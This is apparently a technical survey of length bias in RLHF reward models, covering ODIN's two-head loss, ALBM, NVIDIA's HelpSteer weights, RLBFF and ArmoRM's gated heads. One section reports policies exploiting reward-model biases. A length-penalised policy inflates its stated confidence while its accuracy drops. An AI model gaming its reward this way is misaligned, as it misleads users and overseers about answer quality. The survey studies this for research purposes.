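In the most detailed of these studies, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (AI-generated conversations).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
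| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the third row, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any higher after training, so almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers.

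The length-only reward replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Policies trained on a reward based only on length did about as well as those trained on a real reward model. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to make them more descriptive instead.

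The labels favoured length only mildly, with the longer answer winning in 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs that the models ranked most confidently, and it had lost in most of their most confident mistakes.

Rebalancing the data didn't reliably help. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, the correlation on WebGPT disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

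### Length bias in current reward models

Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa picked it more often when it was padded, while several leading models picked it less often. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for length.

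The older bias toward length hasn't disappeared either. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on a public Skywork dataset had a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench. The paper's correction lowered this only to 0.468.

### Two heads and the loss that separates them

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two heads on one backbone, a quality head with score rQ and a length head with score rL. The loss has three parts.

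The first is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

ranking loss = −log σ( [rQ + rL](chosen) − [rQ + rL](rejected) )

Training on the sum lets the model account for labels that favour length through the length head, so the quality head can stay free of that preference. Suppose people chose the longer of two answers, and it scores 1.0 higher on the length head but 0.2 lower on the quality head. Its total is 0.8 higher, so the loss is 0.37. With the quality head alone, the loss would be 0.80, and training would push harder to raise the longer answer's quality score.

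Nothing in the ranking loss determines which head learns what, so the second part assigns the roles:

length loss = |ρ(rQ, length)| − ρ(rL, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and length is the number of tokens. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and the second pushes the length head's correlation towards 1. The lowest possible sum of the two terms is −1.

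The third part is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' coefficient lists, |WQ · WL|. It is zero when the lists are at right angles, so reducing it during training encourages the heads to use different directions in the backbone's features. Chen and colleagues added it because correlations measured on small batches may not hold for new answers.

A quality head with all its coefficients at zero would satisfy the last two parts without measuring anything. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues normalise both heads' coefficients to a fixed scale. They add the three parts with a weight of 1 on each, and use only rQ to train the policy.

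ODIN needs no human ratings of length because a computer can count tokens, so anyone can check the length head exactly. The quality head is harder to check because it is defined only as whatever predicts people's choices once length is taken out.

### What the quality head learned

Chen and colleagues trained the reward models from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, on about 22,000 examples from Open Assistant. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

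| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN, without the third part | ODIN, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, longer answer preferred | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But the last two rows show that much of the preference for longer answers remained. A rough calculation from them suggests that ODIN's quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the human labels.

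A likely reason is that the correlation pools answers to many different prompts, while accuracy compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for another length correction. The correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N sampling chooses between, the scores of three of the four newest models depended more strongly on length after the correction.

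### Comparing policies at the same length

GPT-4 judged ODIN's policies, and it tends to favour long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score against its average length. A method counts as better if it scores higher at the same length. The score is

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

where each comparison is with Vicuna-7B's answer to one of 300 open-ended prompts.

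The experiments used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler ReMax. The policies trained on ordinary reward models had more tuning and compute, and some also used one of two common remedies, a cap on the reward or a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token. ODIN's best policies still scored higher with both algorithms at every length from 210 tokens up, which is slightly below Vicuna's own average of 220.

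The length penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues point out that a penalty removes only a linear effect of length, and that the right size for it changes as the policy's answers change. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *ODIN* (2024), a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens. The policy trained with a length penalty uses 69 tokens, repeating the correction and offering further help.

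Eight college students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, and they preferred ODIN's answers to those of the length-penalty policies at each length tested. They had instructions to value brevity, but this probably made little difference because the average lengths were similar. The study was small, with 60 prompts per comparison.

### When a good answer has to be long

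Chen and colleagues consider the small loss of accuracy insignificant, because the labels are skewed towards longer answers. They are treating people's preference for longer answers as a mistake. Some of it probably is, but someone who asks for a list of all the countries in Africa needs a longer answer than someone who asks for the largest one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a different correction, acknowledges that the true correlation between preference and length may not be zero, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long answers.

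ODIN's loss allows a long answer to win on a particular prompt, but it rules out an overall tendency for longer answers to score higher, even if they are better on average. If true quality has a correlation of c with length, a score that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − c²) with true quality, which is 0.95 if c is 0.3 and 0.87 if c is 0.5. The reduction is modest on average, but the error is greatest for the longest and shortest answers. The same concern applies to ArmoRM, which corrects its other scores for verbosity, and to NVIDIA's reward models that put a negative weight on it.

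A correlation between score and length mixes padding with completeness, although the two can be told apart. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on both. When answers were lengthened with filler, the judges' bias ranged from +0.44 (Llama 3.3 70B) to −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4), where positive values favour the longer answer. When the shorter answer had been cut off and was less complete, all five chose the longer one in at least 88% of pairs.

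Kim, Oh and Lee object to ODIN on these grounds in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026). They define a preference for a longer answer as a bias only if its content is no better. To teach a reward model the difference, they rewrite answers to change the length but keep the meaning, or to change the content but keep the length. This targets the problem more directly than ODIN, but it depends on an automatic check that the meaning stayed the same.

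### Keeping the length head and weighting it by prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, kept ODIN's two heads but didn't throw the length head away. Their model, ALBM, adds a gate g that reads the prompt x and decides how much length should count:

R = rQ + g(x) rL

They compared it with their own version of ODIN on WebGPT. GPT-4o judged the policies' answers against those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

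| | Ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Errors when people preferred the longer answer | 19.5% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | 64.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Policy's average length in tokens | 261 | 206 | 228 |
| Policy's wins and losses against the ordinary one | – | 28% and 31% | 37% and 28% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the second row "length-sensitive" and conclude that ODIN suppresses length where it matters. But they sorted the pairs by which answer was longer, not by whether the prompt called for a long answer. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors in that row, including on pairs where padding swayed the raters. The error rates therefore don't show how much legitimate preference for longer answers ODIN lost.

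The policy results are better evidence for ALBM, but they don't contradict Chen and colleagues' results. As Lamparth and colleagues note, Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were 55 tokens shorter than the ordinary policy's. Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length. Kim and colleagues also got poor results from ODIN, but their ODIN policy scored below the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

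ALBM's method for determining when length should count is more sensible than ODIN's but less transparent. ODIN gives length no weight in policy training, a rule anyone can read and disagree with. ALBM's gate learns its weights from the same human choices that contain the bias, and an outsider would have to test it on many prompts to find out what it rewards.

Chen and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly to these objections. ODIN's first author, Lichang Chen, later worked on RRM, a method that adds rearranged answer pairs to the training data. In conference slides, Google DeepMind presents RRM as more general than ODIN because it isn't limited to a single known flaw such as length.

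### What a policy does when length stops paying

Correcting for length can make other flaws worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

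Reward models tend to favour confident answers as well as long ones, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may instead gain from sounding sure of itself. This kind of shift has been called reward bias substitution. A length penalty also discourages caveats, because they take up space.

This experiment used a penalty, not a separate length head, so it doesn't show that ODIN has the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, including ODIN, and found that none had been tested on enough other traits of the trained policy to rule out the effect. Among policies that write answers of about 230 tokens, those trained with ODIN scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than those trained on the ordinary reward model (34.6% against 33.9%). But that version of TruthfulQA is multiple choice, and in the penalty experiment multiple-choice accuracy held steady while open-ended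 accuracy fell.

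## NVIDIA's reward models: from five weighted scores back to one

ODIN discards its length head before training a policy. NVIDIA, which helped develop ODIN, released two reward models in June 2024 that instead keep a verbosity head and subtract part of its output when computing the combined score. Four months later, NVIDIA switched to a reward model with a single score. Named qualities later returned as written criteria.

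### Five heads and the ratings behind them

*HelpSteer2* describes the two models, one built on Meta's Llama 3 70B and the other on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. In each model, one layer turns the backbone's features at the end of the answer into five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Regression training fits these scores to human ratings from 0 to 4, so they usually fall in that range.

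The table gives their RewardBench results, along with those of the same Llama backbone trained on older datasets.

| Backbone and training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
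| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

The 340B model's 92.0 was the best published result at the time, and NVIDIA partly credited the separate heads. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained on plain preferences may mistake length for quality. Predicting verbosity as well can teach the model to tell them apart. But the original HelpSteer has the same five attributes, and the model trained on it scored lowest. Better ratings and answers therefore mattered much more than the number of heads.

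### Reading the weights

For users who want a single number, the 70B model's card, NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, recommends this combined score:

R = 0.65 helpfulness + 0.8 correctness + 0.45 coherence + 0.55 complexity − 0.4 verbosity

For the 340B model, the HelpSteer2 paper lists ten weights, but the model has only nine outputs, four of which are unused leftovers from older code. The extra weight almost certainly comes from a typing error, because the paper has "0, 3" where the model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, has 0.3. An auditor who took the helpfulness weight to be 3 would think that helpfulness counted four times as much as correctness, when it counts less than half as much.

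A weight's effect also depends on how widely the scores vary. The table shows each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings in HelpSteer2, which estimates how far a typical difference in that attribute moves the combined score. These figures are approximate because the heads' predictions may vary less than the human ratings.

| Attribute | Standard deviation | Weight, 70B | Typical effect, 70B | Weight, 340B | Typical effect, 340B |
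|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

The helpfulness weight in the 340B model is less than half of that in the 70B model, while the other weights are similar. Helpfulness and correctness ratings almost coincide, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes which answer scores higher. An outsider therefore can't learn much about NVIDIA's priorities from the split between these two weights, and the lower helpfulness weight probably doesn't mean that NVIDIA cared less about helpfulness in the larger model.

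The weight on complexity is easier to interpret but harder to defend. The 70B formula adds 2.2 points for going from language a child could follow, at the bottom of the scale, to expert language, at the top, although expert language isn't better in itself. To make up for that, the simpler answer has to score about 1.5 points higher on both helpfulness and correctness, even if the user asked for an explanation suitable for a child.

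### Where the weights came from

NVIDIA measured its RewardBench results with these weights, which it chose through "a search for optimal weights", apparently on the benchmark itself. Choosing weights on the test data can inflate the result, but probably not by much here. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the search fitted only four numbers to 2,985 items.

For an audit, the search matters more because it shows who made the tradeoff. It produced a verbosity weight of −0.4 because that penalty helped the model match RewardBench's judgments about which answers were better, not because NVIDIA had decided how much brevity is worth. The benchmark's creators made those judgments item by item, for example by preferring a working program to one with a bug, and weren't trying to decide how much to penalize wordiness. A different benchmark could have produced different weights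 for the same five heads.

NVIDIA also used a different formula to train policies. It called the result a goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 helpfulness + 0.8 correctness + 0.45 coherence

This keeps the first three weights of the 70B model and drops complexity and verbosity. For PPO, NVIDIA rescaled the score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the ranking. For iterative DPO, it took ten answers to each prompt and used the one with the highest goodness as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer.

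*HelpSteer2* reports that these three weights best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the other search, which found five weights to be optimal. One search may have maximised the gap between better and worse answers, and the other the number of correct rankings. Anyone who read only the model card would wrongly conclude that NVIDIA had trained its policies against wordiness. To audit a policy, an outsider needs the reward weights used in its training run.

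### Scoring the guidelines' own examples

NVIDIA's rating guidelines include example answers with their correct ratings. Putting these ratings into the formulas shows how the combined score would behave if every head predicted its rating perfectly. Two of the answers respond to a question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments, and the other two to a request for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The ratings are in the same order as the weights.

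| Answer | Ratings | 70B weights | 340B weights | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.60 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 6.70 | 5.51 | 6.95 |
| Long list of eczema treatments | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 6.75 | 5.52 | 6.15 |
| Eczema as a sign of a tainted soul | 1, 0, 3, 2, 1 | 2.70 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

All three formulas rank both pairs sensibly. With the 70B weights, "No" scores 0.90 higher than the full sentence. The complexity and verbosity terms account for 0.25 of this, and the other 0.65 comes from the point that the full sentence lost on helpfulness. Both answers have top marks for correctness and coherence, so the raters presumably took that point off because the sentence was longer than it needed to be. Its length therefore lowers its score twice, and setting the verbosity weight to zero would remove only one of those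 deductions.

The verbosity penalty is also easy to offset. The list of eczema treatments has the highest possible verbosity rating, which lowers its score by 1.6 points, but its technical language adds 2.2. Under the 70B formula, an answer rated 4 on both attributes scores higher than an equally good answer rated 0 on both.

The guidelines mark the tainted-soul answer as unsafe, but none of the formulas includes the safety rating. The answer scores low only because it is also unhelpful and wrong. Dangerous instructions that worked would score far higher. For example, an answer rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, would score 7.9 with the 70B weights. A polite refusal doesn't attempt the task, so by the written definitions it should get 0 for correctness and probably 0 for helpfulness. If it also got 4 for coherence and 1 each for complexity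 and verbosity, it would score 1.95.

Yet the actual 70B model got 92.8% of RewardBench's safety items right, and many of those items require it to rank a refusal above a dangerous answer. So at least one of its heads must not follow the written definitions when a prompt is dangerous.

### Why NVIDIA returned to one score

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024), Wang and colleagues tested whether the four attributes other than helpfulness were useful. They trained two models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, one on all five ratings and the other on helpfulness alone.

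| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness first, then preferences | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The model in the third row starts as the helpfulness model and then goes through Bradley-Terry training, in which stronger preferences count for more. Ratings and comparisons contain partly different information, so using both worked better than using either alone. The last row adds ExPO, which extends the parameter changes from Bradley-Terry training about 50% further in the same direction.

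The helpfulness-only model beat the five-attribute model by only 0.6 points, or about 18 items if every item counted equally, and it did worse on hard chat. So the extra heads made little difference to accuracy, which counts against NVIDIA's earlier suggestion that predicting verbosity had helped. The rise from 88.8 to 92.4 with five attributes probably came mostly from the newer starting model.

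Wang and colleagues prefer one score mainly because it is simpler. Developers no longer have to worry that the five training goals might conflict, and they don't need a weighted sum. But raters still have to trade qualities off against each other, because the guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Each rater decides how much an error or a rambling paragraph should count. This is better than the search in one respect, since people make these judgments while looking at real answers. However, the judgments are spread over about 1,000 raters and aren't written down in a formula.

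The same paper also argues for keeping attribute scores for some uses. A developer can see, for example, that an answer is high in verbosity but low in complexity. The scores are also calibrated, meaning they stay near the 0-to-4 range of the ratings and mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. The researchers call models that produce these scores "somewhat interpretable" and consider them the best type for filtering training data, because a developer can set a fixed cutoff, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

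Calibration makes a score of 3 easier to read, but it doesn't show that the head measures what its name suggests.

Wang and colleagues also tried models that explain their preference in words. They rated this type as the most interpretable, but with this dataset of fewer than 7,000 comparisons, learning to write explanations made the models less accurate. The version that wrote explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

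NVIDIA released the most accurate version as *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, and the model card lists its output as "One Single Float", a single decimal number. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with this reward model rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, while its average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Wang and colleagues think the extra text is useful, since the policy also did well on a benchmark that corrects for length. But the reward model has no verbosity score to check this against.

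### What a single label mixes together

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, continued to use single scores. Their dataset has 40,476 pairs of answers, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions marked which answer was better and by how much, and explained why in a sentence or two. The dataset has no 0-to-4 attribute ratings.

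They also stopped using RewardBench, calling it "no longer relevant". They pointed out that scores were crowded near the top and that some items contained clues unrelated to quality. In the maths questions, for example, the correct answers put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it after a heading. In part of the hard-chat category, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better. These flaws also cast doubt on the 2024 weights, because a search that rewards agreement with the benchmark can fit the weights to the benchmark's flaws as well as to its sound judgments.

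The researchers tested the new models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, logical reasoning, maths and coding. The best Bradley-Terry score on RM-Bench was 82.4, from a model trained only on the multilingual data. The best on JudgeBench was 73.7, from a model trained on the three English subsets. NVIDIA's October 2024 model scored 70.7 on RM-Bench and 66.9 on JudgeBench. Models that wrote a critique before scoring did better, reaching 84.2 and 75.1, or 85.5 and 78.6 when the researchers averaged the scores from 32 critiques. But even a single critique took over 100 times as much compute as a Bradley-Terry score.

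The English Bradley-Terry model was very sensitive to answer length. When the right and wrong answers were both short, it picked the right one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The researchers could detect the problem because RM-Bench contains short and long versions of the same answers. But the model produced only one score, so they had no verbosity weight to adjust and would have had to change the training data or the loss.

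The code subset shows a similar loss of information. Its annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program worked. A model trained on this subset alone scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50. The researchers suggest that this is because the benchmark counts only correctness. Separate ratings for correctness and style would have let a developer ignore style on such questions, which a single preference label doesn't allow.

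### RLBFF: asking about one quality at a time

The written feedback in HelpSteer3 still recorded why people liked or disliked an answer. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned that feedback into yes-or-no judgments on named principles. If a reviewer wrote that some code would be better with inline comments, the extracted judgment would be "includes inline comments: no".

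A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted about 1.2 million principles and had to quote the passage that supported each one. The researchers then filtered the list:

- They removed "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality and not a particular principle.
- They removed the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partly.
- They kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had raised a similar one.

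This left about 33,000 judgments covering 1,414 differently worded principles. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were among the most common themes. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 judgments, and their majority view matched the extracted judgment in 88.9% of cases, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another.

The researchers chose yes-or-no ratings over a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. HelpSteer2 had used guidelines and filtered out outlying ratings to deal with this disagreement.

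The reward model reads the prompt, the answer and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

R = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The score is 0 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90%, and 4.6 at 99%. Users can change the principle without retraining the model, so its single output replaces the five fixed heads and can score many different qualities.

### Who picks the principle

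For the benchmark tests, Wang and colleagues chose a principle for each category of questions. The next table compares their results with those of the single-score Bradley-Terry models. All the models start from Llama 3.3 70B except the last, which starts from Qwen3-32B and reasons in writing before it answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One score, all HelpSteer3 preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
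| One score, best data subset for each benchmark | 82.4 | 73.7 |
| Always asked about "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Asked about a principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 |

When the principle was fixed, the model beat the single-score model trained on all the preferences, but not the best single-score models. So much of its advantage came from the researchers' choice of principles, and some of these choices are questionable.

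For RM-Bench's safety questions, NVIDIA used the principle "safety compliance" when the right response was a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was an answer. The choice of principle therefore reveals whether the prompt should be refused. In real use, someone would have to decide that first, as Meta did with its safety tags for Llama 2. With the fixed accuracy principle, the safety score fell from 96.9 to 92.2.

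The principle for JudgeBench's logical reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to logic puzzles. The model picked the correct answer 74.5% of the time when asked about ethics and 69.4% when asked about accuracy. That gap is about five questions in a category of roughly 100, so it may be chance. Even so, when asked whether an answer was ethical, the model was mostly detecting whether it was correct, which shows that a principle written in plain English can be as misleading about what is being scored as the label on a head.

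The researchers also built PrincipleBench to test how well reward models judge a named quality. It has 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one answer met a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other didn't. The yes-or-no model scored 91.6%, but the ordinary single-score model, which isn't given the principle, scored 89.5%. In most of these pairs, the answer that met the principle was probably better overall too. A stricter test would use pairs in which the clearer answer is the less accurate one.

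The version that reasons in writing scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, below every model without written reasoning. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason focus too much on correctness. They still used this version to train a policy because it did best on the benchmarks that focus on correctness.

In that training, each prompt came with one principle taken from the human feedback. The reward model scored the policy's answers on that principle alone, and the policy didn't see the principle. The method therefore needs no weighted sum, but the training data still sets the balance between qualities. If twice as many prompts come with clarity as with relevance, clarity gets more influence over the policy. An outsider could count how often each principle appears, which isn't possible with single preference labels, but the counts depend on what annotators happened to mention and what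 the filters kept, rather than on priorities anyone chose.

The policy, based on Qwen3-32B, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 on the second version of Arena Hard. With a single-score Bradley-Terry model as the reward, it reached 47.5. This is good evidence that the approach works for training, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using principles, because the better reward model also reasoned in writing and the Bradley-Terry model didn't.

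### The reward models behind Nemotron 3

Nemotron 3 is NVIDIA's current family of language models. NVIDIA used the reward model *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) in the human-feedback stage of training Nemotron 3 Super. It takes a conversation and two possible answers, then gives each answer a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. NVIDIA used an earlier reward model with the same outputs for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. Helpfulness is the only quality either model scores by name, and it again covers the answer as a whole.

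The reward model is also used for a narrower range of tasks than in 2024. According to *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*, NVIDIA trained Super with reinforcement learning on maths, code, science, following instructions and using tools, then used human feedback to refine its conversation. A program can often check results directly in areas such as maths and code, so developers depend less on a general correctness score.

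Named criteria returned in the reward model released under the Nemotron 3 Ultra name. Users can give it one or more written criteria, and NVIDIA's example has it judge both answers on each criterion separately before combining the results. This comes closest to the five heads of 2024, and users can name qualities those heads never covered, including safety. But the model combines the results itself, without a published list of weights. The criteria are optional, so their presence doesn't show that NVIDIA used them to train its own policies.

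Another NVIDIA reward model chooses its own criteria. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 8B BRRM* (2025) describes how it first picks the most important qualities to check in each case, then examines the answers again with those in mind. Its choices may suit each prompt better than a fixed list would, but an outsider can't know them in advance.

Developers still use the original five scores to filter training data, as Wang and colleagues recommended in 2024. NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, a documentation page for its data-preparation software, still lists the 340B model and its five attributes, although NVIDIA has marked the model's hosted version as deprecated. A developer can, for example, keep only answers with a correctness score above 3 and a verbosity score below 2. Choosing these cutoffs is still a value judgment, but anyone can understand them without working out what a weight of −0.4 means.

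## ArmoRM: nineteen scores weighted by a learned gate

NVIDIA's 2024 formulas used the same weights for every prompt. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which also appeared in June 2024, uses a learned gate to set new weights for each prompt. Four of its five developers had worked on Directional Preference Alignment, where the user entered the weights.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues first fitted ArmoRM's nineteen heads to ratings of separate attributes, then trained the gate on preferences between whole answers.

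### Nineteen heads from eight datasets

Wang and colleagues took the backbone from a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters. Several of them had already trained that model, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to predict which answer people prefer overall. They froze the backbone and attached nineteen linear heads.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
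| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, code style, code explanation, code instruction following, code readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | "judge-lm" |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

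Five of the nineteen heads concern code and only one concerns safety. The gate can still give the safety head a large weight, but that head's training labels are only "safe" and "unsafe", with no degrees of harm.

Four heads are not named for a particular quality: UltraFeedback's overall score, the Prometheus score, Argilla's overall quality and "judge-lm". If one of these had the largest weight on a prompt, a reader would learn little about why one answer scored higher than another.

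Some heads look like duplicates. Two are for helpfulness, two are for instruction following, and HelpSteer's correctness resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them apart because different judges had rated them under different guidelines. About 200 people rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Keeping the heads separate lets an auditor see whose judgment each score predicts. Language models also rated CodeUltraFeedback, so at least ten of the nineteen heads predict a language model's ratings.

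The datasets used different rating scales, so Wang and colleagues converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. A safe answer counted as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. According to the conversion formula in the model card, HelpSteer's five rating levels became 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

No answer has all nineteen ratings. An answer from HelpSteer has five, and training ignores the other fourteen. Because the backbone is frozen, the regression then splits into nineteen separate problems:

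for head i, minimise the sum of (ai · f(x, y) − hi)²

Here f(x, y) is the backbone's list of 4,096 features for prompt x and answer y, aᵢ is the head's list of coefficients, and hᵢ is the rating. The sum covers only the answers rated for attribute i. Wang and colleagues saved the features once, then fit the coefficients on a CPU with standard linear regression software.

Each head is fitted independently, so the heads can't interfere with each other during training, which was Meta's concern about a shared network. The drawback is that each head is trained only on its own kind of data. The code-complexity head was trained only on CodeUltraFeedback, yet ArmoRM applies it to every answer, including poems and medical advice.

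The frozen backbone is another limitation. Its features came from training on overall preference, so if that training discarded information needed to judge honesty, for example, the honesty head can't recover it.

### How the gate sets the weights

The gate takes the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so these features can't depend on the answer that follows. They also require no extra computation, since the backbone already computes them before it reaches the answer.

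Three hidden layers of 1,024 units turn the features into nineteen numbers, z1 to z19. A softmax function then makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1:

gi = exp(zi) / (exp(z1) + ... + exp(z19))

Wang and colleagues describe this as a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate sets how much each of several specialised parts (here, the heads) contributes.

The training data contains no correct weights for the gate to copy. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the heads, and trained the gate to make preferred answers score higher:

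loss = −log σ( β [R(chosen) − R(rejected)] )

R is the combined score and β is a learned scale that starts at 100. ArmoRM needs this scale because its combined scores lie close together. If the chosen answer scores 0.05 higher than the rejected one, the formula gives it a 51% chance of being preferred without β, and a 99% chance with β at 100. The scale doesn't affect which answer ranks higher.

The preferences come from ten datasets with about a million pairs in total:

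| Dataset | Pairs |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 |
| Prometheus 2 | 200,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 157,000 |
| SHP | 93,000 |
| PRM-Phase-2 | 80,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 |
| HelpSteer | 37,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | about 30,000 |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 |
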